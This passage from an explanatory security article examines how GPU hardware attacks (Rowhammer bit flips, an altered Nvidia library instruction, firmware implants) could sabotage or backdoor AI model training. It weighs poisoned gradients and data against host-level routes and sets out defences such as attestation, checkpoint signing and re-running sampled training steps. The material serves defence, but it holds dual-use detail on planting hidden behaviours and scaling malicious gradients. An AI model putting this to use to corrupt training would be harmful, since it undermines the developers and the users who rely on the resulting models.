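Other attacks, including EntrySign on AMD CPUs and Mole on phone GPUs, have altered what a processor calculates. On Nvidia hardware, the clearest examples use Rowhammer, which boot checks can't detect because it acts while the GPU is running.

GPUHammer, an attack from the University of Toronto, targeted an RTX A6000 workstation card. The university's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes how the researchers changed the exponent of one of a model's weights. Osborne reports that flipping a single bit reduced a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

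Flipping one bit can change a weight enormously because of how computers store fractions. In the common 16-bit format FP16, five bits hold an exponent that sets the number's scale. The weight 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, or 14, and the format subtracts 15 to get 2⁻¹. If the highest of these bits flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. A weight that large can overwhelm everything else the model calculates. Flipping the lowest of the 16 bits would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005, which might have no visible effect.

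A model with an accuracy of 0.1 per cent is obviously broken, so this sabotage is not covert. Members of the same group later changed the calculation itself, in an attack called GPUBreach. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, they edited a single instruction in a widely used Nvidia library. A change like this can affect every program that runs the altered copy, even if the program's weights and data are correct.

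GPUBreach is the closest public demonstration of altered arithmetic on an Nvidia GPU, but the instruction it changed was in a program that runs on the GPU's main cores, not in the signed firmware on its small processors. None of these demonstrations corrupted a model during training.

#### Why training is a harder target

An implant in firmware would first have to find the weights. The small processors in a GPU handle memory addresses and commands, which don't identify particular layers of a model. Zhu and colleagues' implant only had to match a known string, but finding one layer's weights in 80 GB of changing data would require much more information, probably from a malicious program on the host.

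The structure of a training run can also dilute a change. At each step, the software calculates a gradient for every weight, a number that tells it which way to adjust the weight and how strongly. In one common arrangement, every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes different data, and the cluster averages their gradients. Suppose eight GPUs would each calculate 0.2 for some weight, and an attacker who controls one of them wants the average to be −0.1. That GPU has to send −2.2:

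(7 × 0.2 − 2.2) / 8 = −0.1

This is 11 times the size of an honest value. With 1,000 GPUs, the attacker would have to send −299.8, almost 1,500 times the honest size. Training software usually records gradient sizes and often limits large gradients, so such values would attract attention or lose most of their effect. An attacker could control more GPUs and make a smaller change on each, but would have more implants to hide.

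Averaging does not protect every run. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so the software divides the weights among many. A GPU that holds the only working copy of some weights could change them directly.

The attacker also has to choose a useful change. Random errors might make a model slightly worse, or later training steps might correct them. Planting a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code in response to a certain phrase, requires coordinated changes to many weights. Attackers usually find such changes by training a model on chosen examples, which is far beyond a microcontroller with a few kilobytes of memory. They could calculate the changes elsewhere in advance, but training updates the weights at every step, so the changes might no longer work.

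All of this is easier from the host, where the training program labels each layer by name. An intruder there could add chosen examples to the training data, and the GPUs would calculate the harmful changes themselves. The intruder could also alter a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the software regularly saves to disk. Checks on GPU firmware cover neither the data nor the checkpoints. An intruder who already controls the host would therefore want firmware access less to change the model than to hide or to return after the operator cleans the host.

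### What an operator can check today

The host deserves the most attention. An operator can restrict who has administrator rights and BMC passwords, keep the BMC off networks that don't need access to it, and update the BMC's firmware. Linux now enables the IOMMU by default, but the article quoted in Schneier on Security describes it as off by default in the BIOS. It is therefore safer to check on every running server that the IOMMU is on and not in pass-through mode.

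Operators need to update drivers on a schedule. Cyber Security News (2026) recommends following Nvidia's advisories for drivers and GPU-sharing software, because one outdated driver can weaken an otherwise secure machine. The operator of an A100 cluster could also ask Nvidia whether the cluster's GPUs still accept older versions of Booter, and whether an update can raise the version fuse.

An inventory helps operators find altered or replaced GPUs. They can record each GPU's serial number, VBIOS version, device ID, power limit and ECC setting when it arrives, and check for differences later. Reading these values through both the BMC and the driver would make it harder for one compromised component to hide a change. ECC should stay on, but it may not stop every Rowhammer attack. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that Nvidia spent a year recommending ECC as the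 solution, and that GPUThor, a newer attack on workstation cards, casts doubt on this.

An operator with H100s can turn on confidential mode and require attestation before work starts. Cyber Security News advises releasing encryption keys and other secrets only to machines that have passed. If the training data is encrypted, a GPU with the wrong firmware then never receives the keys to decrypt it. The same article recommends logging attestation results and firmware changes. It also promotes Eclypsium's monitoring product, but its advice does not depend on it.

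The article lists firmware 1.7.0 as the minimum for several H100s in one confidential VM. That may be too low, because the VBIOS flaw described earlier affects Hopper releases up to 1.7.1. If the two version numbers follow the same scheme, a server can meet the minimum and still have the flaw. An operator could instead require 1.8.0 or later, have the verifier reject older versions, and compare each report's GPU identifier with the inventory. The operator also has to verify the CPU's report.

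Checks on the training run can catch sabotage by any of the six routes. If several GPUs should hold identical weights, the training software can hash each copy and compare the hashes. It can also sign each checkpoint when saving it and verify the signature before loading the file, provided the signing key is on a different machine. The signature check would reveal a change to the saved file, but not a change made in memory before saving.

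An operator can also repeat some training steps on a separate machine and compare the results. If the operator repeats a random 1 per cent of steps and an attacker tampers with only one step, the chance of catching it is 1 per cent. If the attacker tampers with 200 steps, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

The repeated step has to start from the same weights and use the same data and random numbers. GPUs often add numbers in a different order each time, which causes small rounding differences. The operator has to either use software settings that prevent this or accept that very small changes will go undetected. The second machine needs separate administrators and, ideally, GPUs from another delivery, because an attacker who controls both machines can make the results match.
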